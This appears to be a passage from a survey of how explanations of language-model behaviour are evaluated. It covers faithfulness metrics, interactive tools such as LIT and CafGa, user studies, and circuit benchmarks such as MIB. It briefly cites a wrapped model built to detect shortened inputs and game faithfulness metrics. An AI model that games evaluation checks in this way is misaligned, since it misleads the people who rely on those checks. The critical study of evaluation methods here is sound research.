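| Beam search | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The method that searches for the best removal scores outperforms the others when only positive texts contain an added sentence. Deleting that sentence leaves a normal negative text, so the drop in the model's confidence correctly reflects the loss of the cue. When both classes have added sentences, deleting one leaves a text with no cue, unlike any in the training data, and the method no longer outperforms the others.

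The low scores for swapped words may understate how accurate the explainers are. About 27% of the words in a text carried the cue, for example "the" instead of "a" or a comma instead of a full stop. A model can get the label right from one or two of these and ignore the rest, so the planted answer is less certain here than in Bastings and colleagues' test. An explainer that correctly leaves out the ignored words loses precision.

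### From planted cues to natural text

This problem is worse in natural text. Most reviews contain several overlapping reasons for a verdict, as in "not bad, great", and explainers often produce different results because they divide the credit among those reasons differently. A test with one decisive token doesn't measure how explainers divide credit.

A planted cue may also get high scores just because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) put watermarks on images and trained models under different conditions. All the feature attribution methods it studied gave the watermarked area clearly higher scores, regardless of how the model had been trained. A made-up token could stand out in a similar way, but the finding doesn't transfer directly because text has no equivalent of brightness. A researcher could check by running the explainer on a second model that saw the same tokens in training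 with unrelated labels. If the tokens still score highest, the explainer's success on the first model is little evidence that its scores can be trusted.

Real shortcuts sometimes resemble planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted shortcuts into film reviews, then examined token scores for negative reviews without them. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", one method gave its highest score to "10", which is plausible. In another review, the top token was "director". With no planted shortcut in the review, there is no known answer to check this result against. The model may have learned something odd about directors, or the method may be wrong.

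### Comparing real explanations with random ones

The tests so far examine explainers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested the metrics themselves. For each text they took one explanation from a real explainer, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and one with random scores. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the real explanation the better score. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two models. These are the averages for BERT:

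| Metric | Diagnosticity | Runs of the model per IMDb review |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 193 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9% | 193 |
| Share of tokens removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 79 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the prediction | 8.1% | 1 |

The last metric scores 8.1%, while a coin toss would score 50%. Removing one token rarely changes a prediction, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the metric usually favours random explanations.

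Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they did well and need few runs. This is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' result, because a metric can separate real explanations from random ones on ordinary models and still be easy to manipulate. But even comprehensiveness favoured the random explanation in nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a score for one text is weak evidence. Two good explainers are also likely to be closer to each other than either is to random scores. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, LIME ranks first of four explainers by the share of tokens removed and last by sufficiency.

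The test assumes that real explainers are more faithful than random scores, which isn't always a safe assumption. In ERASER, for example, attention had worse sufficiency than random scores on e-SNLI. Chan and colleagues prove that if the assumption is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the diagnosticity is off by at most ε. If one in ten of the real explanations were worse than random, the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%, and its lead over the correlation metric would no longer be certain. The test is also somewhat circular, because some of the real explanations came from LIME and occlusion, which removal metrics tend to favour.

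Diagnosticity also depends on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared soft metrics like those in EvalxNLP with the usual ones. The soft versions raised the diagnosticity of normalised comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. Only one of these four figures is above 0.5, the level expected by chance, and only slightly. All four are far below what Chan and colleagues found for similar metrics, although two of the datasets were the same.

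### Tests that intervene on the model

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences. To try to avoid assuming which explanation is better, the researchers edit models to create pairs of explanations where they know which one is faithful. They then count how often a metric gives that one the better score. For example, if a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer, an explanation that mentions her number of albums would be unfaithful. These pairs are a better basis for testing metrics than random scores, provided that the edit changed what the model relies on and not just its answer.

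Interventions can also test an explainer directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 features inside a language model, then altered each feature and measured the effect. The size of a feature's score correlated only weakly with the size of its effect (about 0.26). The scores did not indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down, since the correlation for direction was −0.05, no better than chance. A score based on removing the top features could easily fail to show this.

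Researchers are still some way from agreeing on a test of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which the attributions must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. The second condition answers the out-of-distribution objection, but it wouldn't by itself exclude Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, whose detector was trained on the same shortened texts that the metrics use.

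## Inspecting explanations interactively and testing whether they help people

A table of scores shows how explainers performed on average on texts and edits that someone else chose. With an interactive tool, a user who suspects that a classifier mishandles negation can search for sentences with "not", look at their explanations, change a word and run the model again. But this leaves more room for mistakes, because the user decides which examples to look at and when to stop.

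### A session in the Language Interpretability Tool

Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, describe a browser interface from Google, LIT for short, that shows a dataset, a model's predictions and several kinds of explanation on one page. In one case study, they ask how well a BERT classifier handles negation in film-review sentences:

1. The user searches the data for "not" and finds 56 sentences.
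2. The metrics panel shows that the classifier got all 56 right.
3. The user opens one of them, the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The heatmaps highlight "not" and "ultimate".
4. The user deletes "not", and the prediction becomes strongly positive.
5. The user restores "not" and replaces "ultimate" with "worst", and the prediction becomes mildly positive.

The last two steps are removal tests on a single text. Because a person chose the edits, the new sentences are still ordinary English, which avoids much of the out-of-distribution problem. These tests show that the classifier uses "not" and takes the word it negates into account. To test the rest of the heatmap, the user would also have to change a word with a low score, such as "gangster", and see whether the prediction stays the same. Even with 56 correct answers out of 56, the error rate on such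 sentences could still be about 5%.

LIT can also show two models side by side on the same text, or one model on two texts. Tenney and colleagues use this on a model that decides whether a pronoun refers to, for example, a technician or a customer. They compare sentences with different pronouns, then select the examples about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. In the examples where the pronoun referred to the worker, the model got 83% right with male pronouns and 37.5% with female ones. This may be the most useful finding in their paper, and they found it by sorting the model's errors into groups, without an explainer.

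For single predictions, LIT mainly shows heatmaps laid over the tokens, and users can compare those made with gradients and LIME. None of the original panels measures how faithful the heatmaps are, so when they differ, users have to edit the text to find out more.

### Debugging a prompt

From the start, LIT supported models that generate text, and in 2024 it gained a panel for debugging prompts, called Sequence Salience. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes how the user selects part of a model's answer and sees a heatmap over everything that came before it. Google presents LIT as a prompt debugger in its documentation for Gemma, its family of open models.

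In one example, a developer's prompt asks Gemma to recommend dishes and includes three worked examples. For a customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, the model writes that the customer might not like quiche Lorraine but should try it anyway. The developer selects this sentence, and the heatmap strongly highlights a line in the second worked example. That line says an onion soup contains onions, which a different customer dislikes, yet the next line says the customer has to try the soup. This recommendation is a copying mistake, so the developer corrects it and runs the model again.

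The heatmap led the developer to the right example, although the highlighted line was correct and the mistake was in the next one. Someone who reread all three examples might have found it just as quickly. The developer then added two instructions, including one to give clear advice about dietary restrictions, and the model answered that the quiche was unsuitable. The case study gives the new answer only after both the correction and the added instructions, so it doesn't show which was responsible. A user could find out by putting the old mistake back and keeping the instructions.

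The panel can group tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs, which makes long prompts easier to read. It adds up the scores within each group, so a long segment can outscore a short one even if its individual tokens score lower. For example, a 20-token sentence with 0.02 per token gets 0.40, while a three-token phrase with 0.10 per token gets 0.30. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that this can make long segments look too important, but did not find it a major problem in their examples. They also write that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and treat the heatmap as a guide to what to edit.

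### What other displays favour and leave out

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier tool that explains one example at a time. It shows heatmaps from three gradient methods and has two automatic editors. One swaps words until the prediction changes, and the other deletes as many words as it can without changing the prediction.

In one of their demonstrations, BERT fills a gap in a sentence about someone who rushed to the emergency room to see "her patient". It gives "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%. The heatmap highlights "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues conclude that BERT used the gendered pronoun to predict "nurse". They are probably right, but the heatmap uses the length of each gradient vector, which has no sign, so a user can't see whether "her" made "nurse" more or less likely. Replacing "her" with "his" would show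 which. The user would also have to run the software on many sentences to learn how often BERT uses pronouns this way.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) answers questions in a dialogue. It uses a small model trained to turn a typed question into a command, such as one that computes Integrated Gradients or finds similar training examples. This model chose exactly the right command for 79% to 84% of the questions that people typed in the study. A typical answer is a sentence that names the three most important words. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how much more important those words were than the others, or whether they counted for or against the prediction. The tool also doesn't let users compare two models.

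It can also justify a prediction in a sentence, but a separate language model writes these justifications, so nothing ensures that they reflect how the classifier decided.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which segments of a text get a score. They can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then separate any phrase that interests them. The tool removes random combinations of these segments, asks the model for ten answers to each altered text and counts how many contain, for example, "no". Kernel SHAP then turns the counts into a score for each segment.

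In one example, a restaurant serves only steak tartare and a customer doesn't eat raw meat. GPT-4o-mini correctly advises against the restaurant. With whole sentences as units, the heatmap highlights the two that contain these facts. To check whether the answer took into account that tartare is the only dish, the user makes that phrase and a few others separate units. The new heatmap highlights them, and the tool's fidelity score, based on deletion and insertion curves, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

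The scores suggest that the answer depended on those phrases, but they can't show how the model combined them, so they don't establish the user's conclusion that the model reasoned correctly. The display tends to produce explanations in the user's own terms, and a phrase the user leaves inside a longer segment can't get its own score. The fidelity score gives some protection against users finding what they expect, but Boyle and colleagues admit that it is partly circular because both the explanation and the score come from removing text.

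Interpreto's online gallery has precomputed explanations for three classifiers and three generative models. The user selects a class or an output token and sees which words influenced it. This avoids showing a huge matrix, but the user sees only the dependencies of the tokens they click on. Like Thermostat, the gallery needs no GPU. To see the effect of an edit, the user has to copy the code provided with the explanation and run it elsewhere.

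### How a convincing display can mislead

In another of Sequence Salience's case studies, a model gets a maths problem wrong, and its heatmap is spread evenly over all the earlier answers. The developer suspects that the calculation notes in the prompt are distracting the model and removes them. The new heatmap is concentrated on the numbers needed for the calculation, but the model still gets the answer wrong. Anyone who saw only the second heatmap would probably think the model had understood the problem.

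Highlights can also look right when the cause of a mistake is something they can't show. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone uses Interpreto to debug a classifier of emotions. Kernel SHAP highlights plausible words, but several predictions are wrong. The cause, which no heatmap over the words would show, is that different data sources number the emotions differently. The user finds it after looking at explanations based on the model's internal activations, in which fear and sadness are poorly separated.

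Searching for similar examples can also mislead users about what caused an error. In LIT's third case study, a summarization model produces the phrase "was replaces as captain by former captain" about a cricketer. The user retrieves the 25 training examples whose internal representations are closest to that point in the summary. "Captain" appears in them 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times, which Tenney and colleagues take as a sign that the training data made the phrase likely. But a search for texts similar to a sentence about a captain will return texts that mention captains whether or not those texts caused the error. Comparing the retrieved examples with similar texts from outside the training data, or comparing the model with one trained without those examples, would provide stronger evidence.

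Choosing examples by hand makes all of this worse. Suppose an explainer gives the expected word the top score by luck in one text out of ten. A researcher who browses 20 texts then has an 88% chance of finding at least one good-looking example for a paper. Readers can't tell from that example how many others the researcher passed over.

### Whether people like an explanation

A researcher can ask people which explanation they prefer, measure whether an explanation helps them predict the model's behavior, or measure whether it improves their decisions. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the others.

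CafGa's user study measured which explanations people preferred. Ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, built explanations for five kinds of task. Four other people, all of whom work with AI, then chose the most helpful of three explanations: one that a participant had built, one from Partition SHAP and one from MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the highest-scoring one.

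| Task | Built by a person | MExGen | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Combining several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Understanding long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All tasks | 64% | 28% | 8% |

The percentages are consistent with only 36 choices in total, 23 of them for the explanations people had built. That is a clear preference among these four judges, but they were not asked to predict anything, so the study doesn't show that they understood the model better. People may simply find a heatmap easier to read when its segments match the phrases they would have picked.

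The ratings from the first stage show that people can feel a tool helps them understand a language model without being skilled at using it. The four novices rated CafGa 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.0 from the experienced users. But the novices rated it 6.3 for helping them understand the model, slightly higher than the experienced users' 5.8.

### Whether people can predict the model

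Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, each student saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for new inputs. The student then saw the same examples with explanations and guessed again for the same inputs. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction, and guessed what the model would predict after the input was edited, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

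In the forward test, students had to guess the model's outputs for inputs other than the ones explained, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the correct label would have scored 50%.

They compared LIME with four other explainers. Anchor finds a few words that nearly guarantee the prediction, Prototype shows a similar known example, Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction changes, and Composite combines all four. The table combines both tests and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, along with the students' ratings from 1 to 7:

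| Explainer | Film reviews: change | Film reviews: rating | Income data: change | Income data: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Without explanations, students correctly guessed 63% of the predictions for film reviews and 71% of those for the income data, a table of features. Each change from these baselines has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, so LIME on the income data is the only clear improvement here. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, Prototype improved counterfactual guesses by 9.5 points. They made 20 such comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance, so both results need repeating.

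Students rated LIME's explanations highest on film reviews, but these explanations hardly improved their guesses. Across individual answers, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students guessed better after seeing explanations they rated highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

In one of their failures, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given its top five words, including these three, weights below 0.04, which suggested that changing them would make little difference. Only seven of 13 guesses across all the methods were right.

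InterroLang's study got much higher scores with a weaker design. Six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guessed a classifier's prediction after reading explanations of that same prediction. They were right 95% of the time after seeing a written justification and 85% of the time after seeing an edited text meant to flip the prediction. These figures are consistent with 18 correct guesses out of 19 and 17 out of 20, so one guess changes them by about five points. Participants never guessed without explanations, and they usually saw several kinds before guessing. A justification that mentions several insults also reveals that the classifier predicted hate speech.

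Even so, the study suggests an explanation that seems unhelpful on its own can still be useful when someone has a question to answer. When ten students rated single answers, they called feature importance helpful in 42% of their ratings. In the guessing test, the figure was 83%.

### Replacing people with models

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2020) replaced the person with a second model, the student. A BERT classifier, the teacher, labels film reviews, and an explainer highlights 10% of the tokens in each. The student trains on the reviews, the teacher's labels and the highlights, and then predicts the teacher's labels for new reviews without highlights. The paper measures an explainer's usefulness by how much its highlights increase the student's agreement with the teacher.

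Withholding the highlights at test time keeps an explainer from passing on the label in code. As a control, Pruthi and colleagues tried such a code, which highlights the start of every positive review and the next part of every negative one. The results below are for a BERT student that trained on 2,000 reviews and learned to give the highlighted words more attention:

| Highlights | Agreement with the teacher | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
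|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | | |
| Random | 92.4% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Position code | 88.3% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 92.6% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Attention | 95.2% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

LIME scored best on both removal metrics, but its highlights didn't help this student learn. Attention's highlights helped most. The way the student learned may explain part of this lead, but not all of it, because attention also did best with an LSTM student that has no attention mechanism and learned from 8,000 reviews by predicting the highlights. That student agreed with the teacher on 88.3% of reviews with attention's highlights, 87.1% with LIME's and 85.1% with none. LIME may have done worse because it used only twice as many altered copies of each text as the text had tokens.

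Pruthi and colleagues then used people as the students. Thirty crowd workers in three groups saw 40 reviews with highlights and guessed the teacher's labels for 20 others, half of which the teacher had got wrong. They were right 69% of the time after seeing highlights from attention, 68% after highlights from LIME and 75% after random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the experiment gave no evidence that the highlights that helped the BERT student also help people.

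Some later work includes explanations in the test. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains a student model that also receives explanations for the new texts, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same procedure. An explanation can then help by revealing the label. Both papers justify using a model in place of people by citing a positive correlation between such scores and people's judgments of usefulness, but Hase and Bansal did not find this correlation in their own data.

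Current language models can act as the student without training, because a prompt can hold the examples and explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Each model predicted how a smaller classifier would label new texts, half of which the classifier had got wrong. The prompts contained LIME scores, written justifications or descriptions of patterns in the classifier's activations.

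For three of the four models, explanations raised the scores only slightly. The models often did well without them, scoring above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the names of the classes. A model that gave every text its correct label would score 0.5, so a model that scored 0.7 must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Many of those texts probably mislead both the model and the classifier.

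For a classifier that tells dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's pattern for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". The second description is nearly useless, but the average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

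Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates a new shortcut. When the classes are renamed "Class 0" and "Class 1" so that the language model has to learn from the examples and explanations, an explanation can simply reveal the original name. They added a fake explainer that does only this, giving "surgeon" as the explanation for "Class 0". It scored higher than every real method built on the classifier's activations, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including this fake explainer as a control, using several language models, and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes.

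### Whether people make better decisions

A person might predict a model well and still use it badly. *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, came closer to testing decisions in 2020, with data scientists who worked with a table of census data rather than text. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its actual calculation can be displayed.

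The researchers first observed 11 people at a large technology company as they looked for six kinds of problem in the data and the model. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, and only four people noticed. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

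In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model. But they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable, and their ratings of the model's readiness for deployment did not differ either. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready, although the data still had the planted problems.

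This is evidence that a chart can reassure people regardless of what it shows. The study didn't fully test decisions, because nobody deployed anything and there was no group without explanations. Survey participants also saw fixed charts and couldn't explore the model. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts, and people who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

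A better test of decisions compares people's judgments with correct answers. *Beyond Scores* (2026) did this with trainee teachers who used an assessment tool. The group that received full explanatory support reduced its errors most between the first and second test, and made large misjudgments less often. A group with more limited decision support also improved, but less consistently. The explanations broke each judgment down into criteria a teacher could apply, such as missing prior knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about heatmaps over words. To test heatmaps in the same way, researchers could show one group a text classifier's predictions and another group the predictions with heatmaps, then count how many wrong predictions each group accepts.

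## Comparing explanations of a model's internal workings

A heatmap over the words shows which words affected an output, but not how the model used them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the steps in between by looking for the parts of a model that carry out a task and the concepts that its internal numbers represent. Their methods also give conflicting results, and since 2025 researchers have had shared benchmarks for comparing these methods.

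### Circuits, patching and features

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. In a transformer, the components are mainly attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. In one widely studied task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task might contain some heads that detect the repeated name and others that copy the remaining name to the output.

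Activation patching tests whether a component matters for the task. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, called the counterfactual input, in which Mary gives the apple and the answer is "John". They save one head's output from this run and insert it at the same place during a run on the original sentence. If the logit for "Mary" is normally 4 higher than the logit for "John", but only 1 higher after the replacement, the head accounts for much of the model's preference for "Mary".

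Patching is occlusion applied to parts of the model instead of words. It replaces a head's output with the value that head produces for another sentence, the counterfactual input. This value is less strange than a blank, although the mixture of two runs may still be unusual. The choice of counterfactual input also determines what the test measures. If it contains an unrelated name instead, patching finds whatever separates "Mary" from that name, which is a different task.

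The output of a component is a long list of numbers, and single numbers in it rarely have a recognisable meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list x as a longer list h that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the original from h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the rebuilt list x̂ close to x while keeping the sum of the entries in h small. Each entry of h is a feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a feature for cake. Increasing this feature while the model is writing can push the text towards cake, which is known as steering.

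An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses a language model to label them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict which new passages activate the feature, and the label's score is based on how many predictions are right.

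A vague label gets a low score. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) labelled the parts of a model trained only on Python code. The usual software produced labels such as "snippets of code", which fit every passage equally well. Their version for Python gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". But even a label that predicts perfectly when a feature is active doesn't show what the model uses the feature for.

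### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a public collection of features and labels, similar to Thermostat but for a model's internal workings. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 Small. An early version was a game in which players wrote labels. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

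In March 2025 the collection covered 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion stored activations. By October 2026 its home page listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. The models range from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All have published weights, so the collection doesn't include features of the leading commercial models.

A feature's page shows the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely. Users can search for features by the meaning of their labels, or type a sentence and see which features it activates most. They can also steer a model and draw a graph of the features that led to an output. They can do all of this from their own programs.

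A separate tool by Melissa Wessel shows two Neuronpedia features side by side. Lin and colleagues give the example of comparing a feature of Gemma 3 4B with one from the version trained to follow instructions. Similar labels are weak evidence that two features do the same thing, since each label summarises a handful of passages. Testing both features on the same new sentences is a better check.

### How MIB compares circuits

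Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because researchers usually tested new methods on tasks and scores of their own choosing. It has four main tasks:

- choosing between two names, as in the example with Mary and John
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the question itself gives
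- answering multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level

Researchers had studied the first two tasks extensively. Mueller and colleagues added the others because hardly anyone had studied them, so methods tuned to familiar tasks would have no advantage. The benchmark uses four public models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and each text has fixed counterfactual inputs.

The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding single concepts, and each has a private test set. For the task with the names, the private set contains 1,000 sentences with names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test data. Users upload their circuits, and the benchmark's software scores them on the private set. Since the models are fixed, nobody can wrap a model to raise the score, as Hsia and colleagues did with ERASER's metrics.

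To score a circuit C, the software replaces everything outside it with values from the counterfactual input and measures m, the gap between the logits of the two answers. It does the same for the whole model N and for the empty circuit ∅, in which every component has been replaced. Faithfulness is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

If the gap is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit can also score above 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out may have a larger gap in favor of "Mary" than the whole model does.

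Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help performance and finding everything that affects it. They therefore measure f for circuits of many sizes and compute two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. Here are two invented methods, measured at five sizes:

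| Share of connections kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.45 |

B scores better on CPR because it picks the components that favour the right answer, while A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the whole model. CPR is more useful for finding which parts make the model good at the task, and CMD for explaining how the model behaves, including the parts that make it worse.

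Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. MIB measures circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, but those with up to 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the area. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 5% of the connections and all of it with 10% or more, its CMD would be about 0.07, close to many of the good scores in the benchmark. A low CMD is therefore little evidence that circuits small enough for a person to study are faithful.

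### What the circuit results show

These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
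| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, all at once, which is much faster than patching them one by one. A variant averages gradients over several steps, as the Integrated Gradients explainer does. Information flow routes identifies connections where the output of one component resembles the input of the next, and doesn't require intervening on the model.

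Patching each connection separately does surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, given that it measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together, a weakness occlusion also has with words.

A method's score also depends on how it removes components. Attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 when it uses counterfactual inputs, but 0.29 when it replaces components with their average values. The benchmark uses counterfactual inputs, so methods that do the same have an advantage, just as LIME has an advantage on metrics that delete words.

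Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for the names, the equivalent of planting a shortcut in a text. On this model, attribution patching with average values recovered the known connections slightly better than attribution patching with counterfactual inputs (0.78 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). Patching each connection separately scored 0.28. This ranking is quite different from the ranking by CMD, though one small trained circuit is weak evidence.

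Mueller and colleagues see their results as evidence of real progress in the field, because the benchmark separates good methods from bad ones and newer methods often beat older ones. The gap between random circuits and the best methods supports this, as does the improvement from Integrated Gradients for Qwen-2.5 on the names task. On the less familiar multiple-choice tasks, Integrated Gradients improved CPR for all six combinations of task and model, but it improved CMD for only one and made it worse for three. Progress in finding components that help performance therefore seems to carry over to new tasks, while progress in matching the whole model is less certain.

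### Finding a concept inside the model

MIB's other track covers locating a single variable the model may compute. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. To test whether some features of Llama-3.1 represent this carry, the software runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features the values they have for 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the features represent the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

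The tested methods differ in what they count as a feature. Some select from the plain neurons, meaning the single numbers in the activation list, and others select from the features of public SAEs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions for the variable it is looking for. These are results for Llama-3.1, as percentages averaged over the model's layers. The last two columns come from an additional dataset of facts about cities:

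| What the method selects | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer (colour questions) | Country of a city | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 54 | 77 | 58 | 75 |
| Plain neurons | 47 | 66 | 53 | 68 |
| SAE features | 38 | 58 | 50 | 64 |
| The whole activation list | 35 | 46 | 47 | 53 |

SAE features did no better than plain neurons overall, and usually did somewhat worse. This is a serious result for SAEs, which are meant to provide better units than neurons. But the track covers only concepts that researchers can already name, and people also use SAEs to find concepts they hadn't thought of.

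None of the methods did well on the carry. Mueller and colleagues think the models may not carry a one at all, or may represent it in a way that these methods can't find. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. Four teams entered ten methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team combined several circuit-finding methods. Another removed connections whose effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others.

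The combined method is from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025). Its hybrid version averages the scores that four methods give each connection. On the private test for GPT-2 and the names, the two scores prefer different methods:

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 1.89 |
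| Hybrid | 0.03 | 2.43 |

The difference in CMD is tiny, and it is reversed on the public test. If a curve has a CMD of 0.03, the area under it, which is its CPR, must be between 0.97 and 1.03, so a CPR of 2.43 can't describe the same circuits. The benchmark presumably selects connections by their signed scores for CPR and by the size of those scores alone for CMD. Each row therefore describes two sets of circuits, and the table doesn't identify a single circuit with both qualities.

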